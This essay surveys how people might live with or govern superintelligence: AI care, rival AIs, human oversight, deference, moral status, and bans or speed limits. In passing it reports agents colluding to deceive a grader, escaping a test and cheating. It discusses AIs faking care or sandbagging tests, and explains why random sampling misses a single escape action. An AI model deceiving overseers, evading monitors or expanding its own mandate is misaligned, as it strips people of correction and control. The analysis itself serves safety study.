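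A superintelligence that cared even slightly about humans could keep them alive using little of the energy available to it. Yudkowsky calculates that 800 gigawatts would keep every human body running, which is roughly five millionths of the sunlight that reaches Earth. But he also complains that people fall back on the hope that AIs will "love us like parents" whenever the argument that the solar system is big enough for AIs to spare Earth fails. Hinton's proposal is more reasonable because he wants developers to build that attachment deliberately rather than assume it will appear by itself.

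Hinton admitted that he did not know how to build a mother's care into AI. Mothers' care for their babies evolved over millions of years, and Salib and Goldstein trace the impulse to care to the advantage of helping relatives who share one's genes. AIs share no genes with people. That isn't an absolute barrier, since people bred dogs to be attached to another species. But breeders could see which puppies were friendly, whereas an AI that understood its training could act as if it cared when it didn't.

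An AI that cared for people might still not let them make their own choices. Mothers overrule their children all the time, but children eventually grow up, whereas people would always be like children to a superintelligence. At the same conference, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li rejected Hinton's framing and called for AI that preserves human dignity and agency. An AI that cared only about people's safety and comfort might keep them much as people keep house cats. Good parents also want their children to make their own choices, but instilling that wish in an AI as well would be more complicated and make mistakes more likely.

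If developers did succeed, the care might last. Hinton argued that most AIs with such an instinct wouldn't want to remove it, just as a mother would refuse a way to stop loving her child, because she wants the child to live. By the same reasoning, an AI would also want to keep a botched version of the instinct.

### Balance

People could also rely on many AIs to restrain each other, so that no single AI's goals matter too much. A reader commenting on *Prefer law to values* argues that fair markets arose only once top elites could no longer cheat, and that this might work with AIs too if they were plentiful and "reciprocally competitive". For example, an AI planning to seize a power station would have to expect the others to notice and object.

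The other AIs would be protecting themselves, though, and they could do that without protecting people. Russia, Prussia and Austria were rivals, but between 1772 and 1795 they agreed to divide Poland among themselves. AIs that wanted the same land could decide to share it instead of fighting.

Whether people have any influence in such bargaining depends on how power is distributed among the AIs. Suppose any coalition with more than half of all power gets its way. If two AIs have 49.5 per cent each and people have 1 per cent, either AI can win with people's support, so people matter as much as either of them. If three AIs have 33 per cent each, any two of them can win, and people's 1 per cent never makes a difference. Having more AIs to check one another can therefore leave people with less influence.

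AIs with different goals might find it hard to trust each other, and any AI that helped to rob people could become the next victim. People could also reward AIs that reported a conspiracy. These defences work only if the AIs really are different. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged tens of thousands of messages about deceiving their grader. Copies of one system have much less to bargain over than rivals do, so even a thousand copies of the same model would do little to balance one another. Salib and Goldstein oppose a right to make copies for this reason.

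### Continued human control

All these arrangements leave part of the decision to the AIs, whereas under continued human control, people would still decide what AIs are for and could stop them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines effective human agency as people's practical ability, through suitable institutions, to shape important objectives, challenge decisions and change the arrangements that govern AI. People can delegate tasks and still have this ability. For example, airline passengers can't fly the plane, but they can choose another airline, and regulators can ground the fleet.

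An off switch is enough for weak systems. Salib and Goldstein give the example of GPT-4, which its makers could turn off instantly. As AIs become more capable and take on more work, people also have to recognise when something is wrong, be willing to accept what they lose by stopping, and have another way to get the work done. A hospital that uses AI for every diagnosis can't safely switch it off unless enough of its doctors have kept up their skills.

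Checking a random sample of an AI's decisions can catch frequent misbehaviour but will probably miss a rare, serious act. If people check 1 per cent of the decisions, and can always recognise a bad one, an AI that makes 100 bad decisions has about a 63 per cent chance of being caught at least once (1 − 0.99^100). An AI that needs only one bad decision to escape control has a 1 per cent chance of being caught. People would therefore have to identify the dangerous decisions in advance and check every one. As the gap between AI and human abilities grows, people will find it harder to identify these decisions and to recognise what is wrong with them.

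People could use weaker AIs to help check stronger ones, or refuse to give the strongest systems access to money, weapons and laboratories. Both options have drawbacks. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that human oversight will be too slow and too expensive for companies to maintain voluntarily. A bank that waits for a person to approve each trade will lose business to one that doesn't. Competition may therefore lead companies to give up human control, even if every AI obeys instructions.

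### When institutions no longer need people

Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could lose control without any AI attacking them or breaking the law. Governments, markets and cultures serve people fairly well today because people steer them deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and because they depend on human work and thought. A government that mistreats its citizens may run short of taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If AI takes over the work, that dependence disappears. People also become less able to steer these systems, because without wages they have less to spend and less to bargain with.

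The losses could reinforce one another. Companies could spend their profits from AI on lobbying for rules that favour more automation. A state that relied on taxes from those companies would need its citizens less and have less reason to listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end with people unable to influence events or even secure what they need to survive.

*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a similar process within an institution. Officials see human judgement as an expensive bottleneck and bypass it, people lose the expertise they no longer use, and eventually nobody can challenge the AI's decisions. People can still vote, but their votes no longer determine much. The process may begin while people are still working. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that teams of people and AI assistants will compete with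 unaided people before autonomous AIs do. The teams' work will win if it costs less, even if it reflects human values less well.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include only the feedback that makes matters worse. They show a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, whereas people in real societies argue, organise and fight back. He argues that the most serious disruption may come partly from how people react to the expected arrival of advanced AI. This is a good reason to doubt that the decline would be smooth or inevitable. It is less reassuring about how a conflict over AI would end, because the opposition's strength depends on when it comes. Restrepo notes that if half of all people stopped working today, the economy would collapse. In the economy he describes, nobody would miss their work, so a strike would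 achieve almost nothing.

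## Trust, authority and moral claims between unequal minds

Even if no AI ever threatened anyone, people would have to decide when to follow the advice of an agent that knows more than they do, and whether it should ever have the final say. They would also have to work out what they owed the agent and what it owed them.

### Predicting the result but not the moves

Vinge once tried to write something close to the story of the first human with amplified intelligence. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* quotes his account of the editor's reply: "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." A writer can't describe what a much smarter character would do without being that smart.

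The same is true in chess. Anyone who could predict every move of IBM's Deep Blue could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. Its programmers couldn't play that well, so they couldn't predict its moves. But they knew it would try to win, and the stronger they made it, the surer they could be that it would win. Vingean uncertainty is this combination of uncertainty about the actions and confidence about the result. *Belief in Intelligence* gives the example of a friend driving someone to the airport. The passenger can predict that they will reach the airport without being able to predict each turn.

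Arbital makes the idea more precise by imagining a second player, RandomBlue. Before each of Deep Blue's moves, an opponent assigns a probability to every legal move. RandomBlue picks its moves at random using those same probabilities. The opponent's forecast for any single move is the same for both players, yet the opponent should expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. A surprising move from Deep Blue is probably a good one that the opponent overlooked, while a surprising move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder. Because the opponent knows that Deep Blue is trying to win, it can predict more than the probabilities of individual moves would allow.

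All this depends on knowing the goal. If the driver secretly wanted to go somewhere else, better driving would only make the passenger more likely to miss the flight. The more capable an adviser is, the more the result depends on what it is trying to do. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* applies this to building AI, where whoever approves the design of a smarter agent must do so without knowing exactly what the agent will see, think or do.

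### Answers people can check

Sometimes nobody needs to know the adviser's goals, because checking an answer is much easier than finding it. Finding the factors of 8,051 by trying the prime numbers in order takes 23 divisions, but checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication, whether or not the person who suggested those numbers is honest. A far bigger example is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge and Claude completed in November 2026. Hardly anyone could have found it and nobody has read all of it, but a computer can check each step. People only had to make sure that the checkers were sound and that the final theorem was the one they wanted.

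A twenty-year economic policy is different. If an adviser recommends a tax reform and the country is rich twenty years later, it might have become rich anyway, and nobody can run those years again without the reform.

Successes with long-term policies also accumulate too slowly to be good evidence. An AI that makes 1,000 diagnoses without an error probably has an error rate below about 0.3 per cent, since one with a higher rate would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of doing so. Five successful twenty-year policies in a row would take a century, and by the same standard they would rule out only failure rates above about 45 per cent. The adviser could provide more evidence by publishing yearly forecasts or trying the reform in a few regions first, but a policy that does well for five years can still do badly over twenty.

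People already delegate economic decisions to experts at central banks. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, explains why this works fairly well. Legislators can see whether inflation is on target, question the bank's officials and replace its leaders. Even if they can't follow the bank's reasoning, they can still check inflation and replace the leaders. Rost argues that a vastly more capable adviser would weaken all these checks at once, because each requires overseers who can judge its performance for themselves. Such an adviser could also anticipate and influence the statistics used to judge it.

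### How far to defer

*Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) compares two views of how users should treat the judgement of an AI that is more reliable than they are. The first, which the philosopher Linda Zagzebski defends for human authorities, is that the authority's judgement should replace the user's own reasons. The second, which Lange prefers, is that the judgement should be one reason among others, though often a very strong one.

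The case for replacement rests mainly on arithmetic. Suppose a doctor and an AI answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions. The doctor gets 70 right, the AI gets 90 right, and their mistakes are independent.

| | Doctor right | Doctor wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **AI right** | 63 | 27 |
| **AI wrong** | 7 | 3 |

A doctor who always follows the AI gets 90 answers right, while one who follows it in only half of the disagreements gets about 80. But the doctor's own opinion is still useful because it shows which cases need a second look. When the two agree, they are right 95 per cent of the time, and when they disagree, the AI is right only 79 per cent of the time. A doctor who stopped forming opinions would lose that warning, and Lange also worries that such doctors would lose their skills.

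This argument gets weaker as the AI improves. If the AI were right 99.9 per cent of the time, the doctor would be right in only about one disagreement in 430, and hardly anyone would keep looking.

Lange says users should not defer to an AI if the question is outside the area in which people have tested it, if the AI shows bias or repeated errors, if a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or if the user has evidence that the AI probably didn't consider. These rules are sensible for a diagnostic system. With a superintelligence, the only comparably reliable authority would be another AI, and users would rarely have evidence that the superintelligence had missed, apart from private facts about themselves.

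People may also defer to an AI because it seems authoritative. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) argues that reading a model's reasoning encourages people to regard the model as a superior thinker and defer to it. People treat a calculator as an instrument, even though it also gives reliable answers.

### What would count as good faith

The doctor's arithmetic assumes that the AI is trying to give the right answer. Behaviour is evidence of this only if an honest adviser is more likely to behave that way than a dishonest one. A friendly manner and a clear explanation are almost worthless as evidence, because a dishonest adviser is about as likely to offer them. Admitting a mistake can be stronger evidence, depending on the mistake. If an honest adviser would admit it 90 per cent of the time and a dishonest one 80 per cent, the admission barely changes the odds. If the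 dishonest one would admit it only 10 per cent of the time, because nobody else would ever have found out, the admission multiplies the odds of honesty by nine.

The most useful evidence would therefore come from behaviour that goes against a dishonest adviser's interests, such as recommending a policy that reduces its own influence, or giving the same advice when it believes that nobody will check. But an adviser waiting for one very large opportunity could accept many small losses. No record of good behaviour can completely rule this out, so people would also want to examine how the system works inside.

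Rost distinguishes reasoning that people can't follow because they lack the tools to inspect it from reasoning they couldn't follow even with full access. Only the first problem has a technical solution. But people may not need to follow all of a system's reasoning to trust it. It might be enough to detect whether the system presents a claim to users as true while treating it as false in its own planning, which could be much easier than understanding its reasoning about economics, for example.

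### A benevolent adviser who is always better informed

Being right doesn't by itself give anyone the authority to decide. The philosopher David Estlund calls the opposite assumption the "expert/boss fallacy". Rost's legal example is a 2016 ruling in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a program that predicts whether offenders will commit further crimes, but not to let it determine the sentence. COMPAS was a poor expert, since later research found that it predicted no better than untrained volunteers. The harder case is an adviser that is benevolent, always knows more than the people it advises, and has somehow proved both.

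Several arguments for self-government fail in that case. The political scientist Robert Dahl objected to rule by wise guardians partly because no group of people has the necessary knowledge and virtue, but this adviser has both. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz held that an authority is legitimate if obeying it helps people do what they already have reason to do. The adviser might easily pass that test, though Raz applied it only where people can still judge the authority's performance.

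Philip Pettit defines freedom as the absence of anyone with uncontrolled power to interfere in one's life. A slave with a kind master is not free, even if the master never gives an order, because the master could give one at any time. By this standard, a benevolent superintelligence that ruled people would dominate them, but one that only advised them, and that they could dismiss, would not.

*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) doubts that people could keep an adviser in that role. Legitimate authority depends on consent that people can withdraw, and nobody would be qualified to resist the judgement of an adviser that everyone regarded as superintelligent. People would defer blindly and lose some self-respect. This is a real danger, but people often refuse expert advice without claiming to know better. A dying patient can accept everything a doctor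 says about chemotherapy and still prefer a shorter life at home. The doctor can predict what each choice will be like, but those predictions don't determine which life the patient wants.

This is the best reason for people to keep the final say, and it is strongest when they bear the consequences themselves. But if a city rejects the adviser's plan for flood defences, children who had no vote may drown. Supporters of self-government then have to say how many deaths they would accept to preserve it, and they can't plausibly say any number. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Steingrüber and Baum, 2025) considers a related question, whether experts or the public should choose an AI's values. It identifies the most promising objection to letting experts choose as the risk of coercing other people, but notes that this depends on whether an AI's values can really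 coerce its users. The objection doesn't apply to an adviser that people can ignore, since such an adviser doesn't coerce them.

An AI that gives good advice could still gradually come to rule. Rost expects legislatures to hand over one more area each time the AI does well. In emergencies, it might exceed its mandate and get approval afterwards. Since policies overlap, it could also always argue that its task required control of something else. Each step might be sensible, but people could eventually forget how to use their right to refuse. Rost assumes a single AI, and acknowledges that several with different aims might check one another.

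### Whether a greater mind could matter more

A much more capable mind might also have a higher moral status than a person, meaning that it would count for more in its own right. Philosophers have mostly discussed this possibility for enhanced humans, but their arguments concern mental capacities, which machines might have too.

Allen Buchanan doubts that anything could have a higher moral status than a person. Agar (2012) explains in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status* that Buchanan treats personhood as a threshold, so anyone who can reason about what to do and hold others to account has full moral status. People differ greatly in how well they reason, but nobody concludes that better reasoners have more rights.

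Jeff McMahan replies that even a person's protection against being sacrificed is a matter of degree. Most people would accept the deaths of a few nuclear workers if nothing else could save a town. So it is permissible to sacrifice one innocent person if doing so saves enough lives, and sacrificing a being of higher moral status might require saving more.

Agar thinks there may be more than one threshold. A language school might put everyone who knows between 1,000 and 3,000 words of Spanish in the same class and still have an advanced class. He points out that people already recognise three levels: rocks, which don't count at all; animals that can feel; and persons. He thinks a fourth level is likely because mental capacities could improve so much further. In his view, people can't describe that level because they lack the relevant capacity, so they should defer to beings who have it, just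 as he defers to mathematicians who tell him that 0.999... equals 1.

Three levels are weak evidence for a fourth, and each step so far has involved a new kind of capacity, first feeling and then reasoning about right and wrong. Reasoning faster or about more things might not count as another. The comparison with mathematics is also weak. Someone who doubts that 0.999... equals 1 can check it by calling the number *x* and subtracting it from 10*x*, which gives 9*x* = 9. Nobody could check the enhanced beings' judgment that they mattered more, and they would be judging their own case. Douglas (2013), in *Human enhancement and supra-personal moral status*, nevertheless argues that Buchanan's response to such worries fails, and then offers another.

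If Agar is right, people could suffer even if the superior beings treated everyone as they deserved. Researchers give monkeys Parkinson's disease to find treatments, and human patients get those treatments first. Beings of higher status might be entitled to use people in the same way. Anyone who defends such experiments because people are more intelligent than monkeys would find it hard to object to this treatment. Agar concludes that it would be wrong to risk creating such beings.

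### Why intelligence may not be what counts

McMahan's *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement* (2009) discusses a well-known difficulty for any view that ties moral status to mental capacity. Some people have cognitive disabilities so severe that their capacities are no higher than those of some animals, yet most of us believe that sacrificing them would be just as wrong as sacrificing anyone else. That belief would be false if moral status rose with intelligence.

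In *The stakes of AI moral status* (2025), Carlsmith starts from pain instead. He describes Jeffrey Lawson, a baby whose doctors paralysed him with a drug and operated on his heart without anaesthetic. His mother was told that nobody had shown that babies feel pain. The operation was terrible for reasons unrelated to his intelligence. Likewise, a superintelligence that felt nothing might have no more claim to protection than a calculator, although Carlsmith leaves open whether moral status requires consciousness. Intelligence may still affect what harms a being, since someone with plans for the next fifty years loses something by dying that a mouse doesn't.

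Institutions already take different positions on whether AI systems have experiences or moral status. *Functional Emotions and the Pope's Encyclical on AI* reports that Pope Leo XIV's 2026 encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, denies that AI systems have experiences or feel joy or pain. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which Carlsmith helped to write, is undecided about Claude's moral status. As quoted in *The Vatican, AI Legal Personhood, and Claude's Constitution*, it aims neither to overstate the likelihood that Claude has moral status nor to "dismiss it out of hand". Carlsmith points out that mistakes in either direction can do harm. For example, someone who wrongly attributes moral status to teddy bears might save two of them from a fire instead of a child.

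### Minds that gain more from the same resources

Digital minds could have enormous moral claims even if each one had only the status of a person. Shulman and Bostrom's *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020) calls a being a "super-beneficiary" if it is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being, and a "super-patient" if it has a higher moral status than a human. The paper lists nine ways in which digital minds could get more well-being than humans from the same resources.

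| Path | How it could work |
|---|---|
| Reproduction | Copying a mind takes as long as copying a file |
| Cost of living | No need for food, housing or medicine |
| Subjective speed | Many years of experience in one calendar year |
| Share of pleasure | No boredom or hunger to limit enjoyment |
| Range of pleasure | Joys more intense than a human brain allows |
| Cheap preferences | Wanting only things that are easy to provide |
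| Strong preferences | Wanting things more than any human can |
| Other goods | More knowledge, achievement or friendship |
| Size of mind | Minds larger or smaller than ours may be more efficient |

Some of these depend on disputed theories of welfare, but the first two apply under almost any theory. If the energy that supports one person for a month could support ten digital minds for a year, it would sustain 120 times as much life.

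Ordinary principles of fairness become hard to apply when digital minds far outnumber people. Suppose a country of 10 million people pays everyone a basic income of $20,000 a year. If 990 million digital minds become citizens and the budget stays the same, everyone gets $200 a year. That might be plenty for a digital mind, but a person couldn't live on it. The digital minds would also have 99 per cent of the votes.

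An online response, *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'*, objects that Shulman and Bostrom confuse a single mind outweighing a person with many minds outweighing a person together. The objection is right about reproduction, since copying a mind doesn't strengthen any copy's claim. Rules about copying could solve the problem of numbers, but not the problem of a single mind that gained a million times as much from every dollar as a person does.

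Shulman and Bostrom argue that such rules need not be discriminatory. If people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, governments would surely limit births or require parents to pay a deposit. If people could duplicate themselves, the copies might have to share one vote.

They also propose a compromise in which super-beneficiaries get 99.99 per cent of all resources and humans get 0.01 per cent. Someone who cared only about total welfare would consider this nearly as good as giving the super-beneficiaries everything. Humans might like it nearly as much as having everything, because if digital minds made the economy a million times larger, 0.01 per cent of it would be 100 times today's whole economy. The hard part is making the deal last once humans are a tiny and much less capable minority.

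One solution is to design digital minds that want to keep the deal. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that choosing someone's desires to guarantee their consent is troubling, and that most people would object to doing it to children. They reply that a programmer has to give a new mind some preferences, since there is no natural default. But having to choose doesn't make every choice acceptable. A mind built to enjoy servitude would also consent, so we can't infer from its consent that the arrangement is fair.

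### Keeping control and behaving decently

Carlsmith's essay series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI* is about how agents with different values should treat one another. Carlsmith largely accepts that neither nature nor intelligence guarantees good values. But he thinks this belief can lead people to want control over everything, because any agent with different values then looks like a threat. In a 2024 lecture summarising the series, he notes that the same logic applies among humans. If small differences in values matter enormously once someone has unlimited power, your mother, with that power, might create a universe you would find worthless.

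His alternative draws on the ways people already live with disagreement. A neighbour with a dull hobby is entitled to be left alone in their own garden, but not to torture anyone there. An AI that killed everyone would do wrong by killing and stealing, whether it did so to make paperclips or to make room for happier minds. On this view, a super-beneficiary wouldn't be entitled to take what belongs to people just because it would gain more from it, nor could people do as they liked with a weaker mind because they had more power.

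We can treat another agent decently without assuming that it is friendly. *Gentleness and the artificial Other* (Carlsmith, 2024) contrasts two men who sought contact with animals. Craig Foster slowly befriended an octopus off South Africa. Timothy Treadwell lived among Alaskan grizzlies for thirteen summers and refused to carry bear spray or put up an electric fence, and in 2003 a bear killed and ate him and his girlfriend. Treadwell was right to see the bears as fellow creatures, but he could have put up a fence without wronging them.

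Robin Hanson thinks that much of the fear of AI is prejudice against outsiders, and that future humans will have strange values too. Carlsmith replies in *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?* that some differences do justify fear, such as a neighbour's desire to murder. He takes the point about future humans more seriously. Hanson observes that we are glad the ancient Greeks didn't get to set our values, but Carlsmith answers that nearly everyone, including people with terrible values, is glad of the process that gave them their values. A reader adds that AIs needn't form a single group, just as clever people don't band together against everyone else. If so, people could judge each AI system by what it does.

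The conflict between safety and decent treatment is clearest in laboratories. Kyle Fish, who works at Anthropic, told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that, on some theories of welfare, developers could wrong models by restricting them, monitoring them, deceiving them in tests or shutting them down. These measures differ in how much harm they might do. Unlike a prisoner, who loses years of life, a program that is paused and later restored loses none of its own time. Developers can therefore keep an off switch and avoid the worst possible wrong by saving a system instead of deleting it. Deceptive tests are harder to avoid, because a model that knows it is being tested may behave well only for the test.

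Carlsmith doubts that proving AIs have moral status would be enough to protect them. Slaveholders knew that slaves were conscious. When he discussed eating meat with people, they often told him it was wrong but they did it anyway.

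## Whether to build superintelligence, and how a rule could name it

Agar thinks it would be wrong to risk creating beings that matter more than people. Most opponents of superintelligence worry instead that it might kill everyone. Others want to build it carefully, threaten rivals who try to build it first, or drop the idea altogether. Each position depends on claims that could turn out to be false. Anyone who wants a law also needs a definition of superintelligence that an official could apply.

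### Prohibition

The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 Statement calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The ban would stay in place until scientists broadly agreed that developers would build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supported going ahead. More than 71,000 people have signed. Bloomberg Law named Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, among the early supporters, so support isn't limited to one political camp. The Statement doesn't specify who would judge whether scientists agree or how much public support is enough.

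The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has drafted a treaty to put such a ban into effect, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue there that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction is unacceptable, because the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely. They think nobody knows how to give an advanced AI the goals its makers intend. They estimate that a Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States stopped alone, so they want the two countries to lead a worldwide halt.

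The halt might last decades. Scher and colleagues would consider ending it once researchers had spent years successfully solving problems with AI systems' goals and agreed on which methods work. They accept that the world would lose some benefits of AI in the meantime, and that governments could abuse the power to monitor chips and researchers. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) includes, as a last resort, cyber and military attacks on facilities developing superintelligence.

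### Slowing down

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It asks the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever becomes necessary, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). It doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet. Willison (2026) gives a later count of 1,324 signers, including Ilya Sutskever and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

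The letter's main premise is that no company will slow down alone, because its competitors would overtake it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the events that made the idea popular. In June, Anthropic called for a globally coordinated way to pause and disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of its internal code. A week before the letter, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped from a test. OpenAI endorsed the letter, and its statement, quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, indicates that it would support actually using a brake if AI development accelerated so much that the world needed to control the pace.

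Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants legislation sooner. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators who work inside the companies, government powers over the pace of development, and a "speed limit" on AI that builds its own successors. The limit would make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic already applies a 14-day version to itself.

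Amodei opposes a complete stop because he thinks it is infeasible, would give up great benefits and could let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. A company with so much to lose might be slow to reach that conclusion, which is a good argument for his proposal to put outside evaluators inside the companies. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that his plans met an unfriendly reception outside Anthropic.

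### Building it under human direction

Amodei also makes the companies' case for building. He began his career as a biologist and went into AI because he expected it to speed up the search for treatments for major diseases. He argues that the risk of disaster depends on how developers train, test and release their systems, unlike the fixed odds of a dice roll, so a careful company can reduce it, partly by setting an example. He asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice.

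Amodei acknowledges that a leading company also speeds up the whole field, so his argument holds only if good practices spread fast enough to outweigh the acceleration. The evidence so far is mixed. Several companies have adopted similar safety measures, but Gray Swan found that some companies' agents cheat far more often than others'. If careless competitors kept up with careful ones for years, the case for taking part would be much weaker.

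The US government has mostly relied on voluntary promises. In September 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The accord creates no binding rules, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

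### Deterring rivals

*Superintelligence Strategy* is a March 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who later joined Meta to lead its Superintelligence Labs. It argues that a state racing to build superintelligence would threaten its rivals whether it succeeded or lost control of the system. Rivals would therefore sabotage the project by launching cyberattacks on its training runs or, in the extreme case, bombing its data centres. If every state expects this, each has little reason to race. The paper calls this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. It also recommends keeping AI chips and dangerous models away from terrorists.

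The strategy works only if states can see what their rivals are building and damage it in time. It would fail if developers could hide their computers, or if better algorithms made large data centres unnecessary. States also need to know what would provoke an attack. A missile launch is obvious, but an AI project improves in many small steps, and a government that waited for proof of superintelligence would act too late. So even without a treaty, deterrence needs a fairly clear threshold for attack.

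### Welcoming successors

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (in which a system learns from rewards), expects AI to succeed humanity and thinks people should see this as good news. In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that succession is inevitable because no authority can decide for all of humanity, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, they won't stop at the human level, and the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. He suggests that people could regard AIs as their offspring and take pride in them.

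A treaty that held for decades would undermine Sutton's claim that nobody can decide for everyone. His claim about power is also less certain than he suggests, since intelligence doesn't always bring power. But even if all four claims are true, it follows only that succession will happen, not that it will be good. That depends on what the successors are like. If they had no experiences, for example, nobody would be there to enjoy the future they built. So even someone who shares Sutton's hopes has a reason to delay, because a delay would give people time to find out what the successors would be like.

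### Rejecting the idea

Narayanan and Kapoor think AI's power matters more than its intelligence, and they expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they recommend making society more resilient to many kinds of failure. They argue that restricting powerful AI to a few approved companies would concentrate power and leave everyone depending on those companies' defences. They would presumably have to reconsider if AI spread far faster than earlier technologies, or if ordinary security measures repeatedly failed to contain it.

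James O'Sullivan, a scholar of digital culture at University College Cork, makes a more political objection in *The Politics of Superintelligence*, a December 2025 essay for Noema. He argues that treating superintelligence as inevitable gives a small group of technologists authority over the future and distracts from the harm that existing systems do. This is a fair criticism of companies that announce superintelligence and then offer to manage it. It applies less well to people who want to ban superintelligence, since they deny that it is inevitable. The danger could also be real even if the idea is politically useful, and O'Sullivan's concern about who decides would still apply.

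### Three legal definitions

Compton (2026) reports in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* that Trump signed an order on 29 September 2026 making "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI in general. That usage might cover even a spam filter, so a law against superintelligence can't rely on the word alone.

Two American bills define superintelligence. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* summarises the bill Sanders and Casar announced in September 2026. The table compares both bills with MIRI's draft treaty.

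| Text | Definition of artificial superintelligence | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk Evaluation Act | AI that has, or could easily gain, three features: it works autonomously for long periods towards broad objectives; it can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains or tasks"; and it might modify itself "in ways that could plausibly circumvent human control or oversight" | In a Senate committee since 29 September 2025 |
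| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | AI that matches or exceeds people "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or could "plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity" | House bill 10538, not passed |
| MIRI's draft | AI so far above human ability that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity" | A proposal, which no government has adopted |

Neither bill's definition requires an AI to be far better than people. "Match or exceed" describes AGI, and "most" is much weaker than the "virtually all" of the usual definitions. The Risk Evaluation Act narrows its definition by requiring all three features. In the other bill, either part is enough, and the models of late 2026 may already satisfy the part about abilities. They match or exceed trained people at mathematics, diagnosis and some kinds of research, which is arguably a broad range. The sponsors say they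 want to stop machines that people can't control, but their wording could cover products people use every day. This is a serious drafting problem because the bill would also have a new agency supervise the destruction of any superintelligence.

MIRI's definition fits the danger better, but nobody could safely test for it. It also doesn't require breadth, so a system that was superhuman only at designing and spreading diseases could qualify.

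These definitions all describe what a finished system can do, so they wouldn't help an inspector who visited a laboratory before the system existed. The Risk Evaluation Act's definition would be hard to apply even afterwards, because it uses words such as "potentially" and "plausibly". These problems are less serious than they might seem, because the bill doesn't ban superintelligence and uses the definition only to specify what officials should look out for. It would make developers submit models trained with more than 10^26 operations to a government testing programme, and would fine those who refused at least $1 million a day.

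In its draft, MIRI solves the problem by presuming that anyone who trains an AI beyond a set limit without permission is trying to build superintelligence, so inspectors only have to measure the training. Drink-driving laws work similarly. The police measure the alcohol in a driver's blood and don't have to prove that the driver would have crashed.

### What an inspector could measure

The amount of computing used in training is the easiest thing to check in advance, because training takes specialised chips that inspectors can count. MIRI's draft requires approval and monitoring for training runs above 10^22 operations and bans new ones above 10^24. It also requires inspection of every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. At full speed, 16 of these chips perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second, so they would take a week to reach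 the monitoring threshold and two years to reach the ban. A small hidden cluster could therefore evade the monitoring requirement but would struggle to complete a banned training run.

The limit is lower than the roughly 4 × 10^24 operations that Scher and colleagues estimate it took to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that anyone can download. People could keep using such models, but nobody could train another with as much computing.

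Computing is also a poor measure of ability, because methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model trained with 10^24 operations a little over four years from now would be as capable as one trained with 10^26 today. They would therefore restrict research as well as training. They dislike doing so, but if research were unrestricted, the limit would have to keep falling until it covered home computers.

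Test scores measure ability more directly, but inspectors can't test a model before its training begins. Testing a finished model can prevent its release, which is too late if the danger begins inside the laboratory. Examining the model at intervals during training would help, and MIRI's draft lets inspectors pause a monitored run if they find something alarming. But any fixed score goes out of date quickly. FrontierMath's top tier went from almost unsolved to almost completely solved in 14 months, and it would be hard to say which score in between marked the approach of superintelligence. A model that recognised the test might also deliberately do badly.

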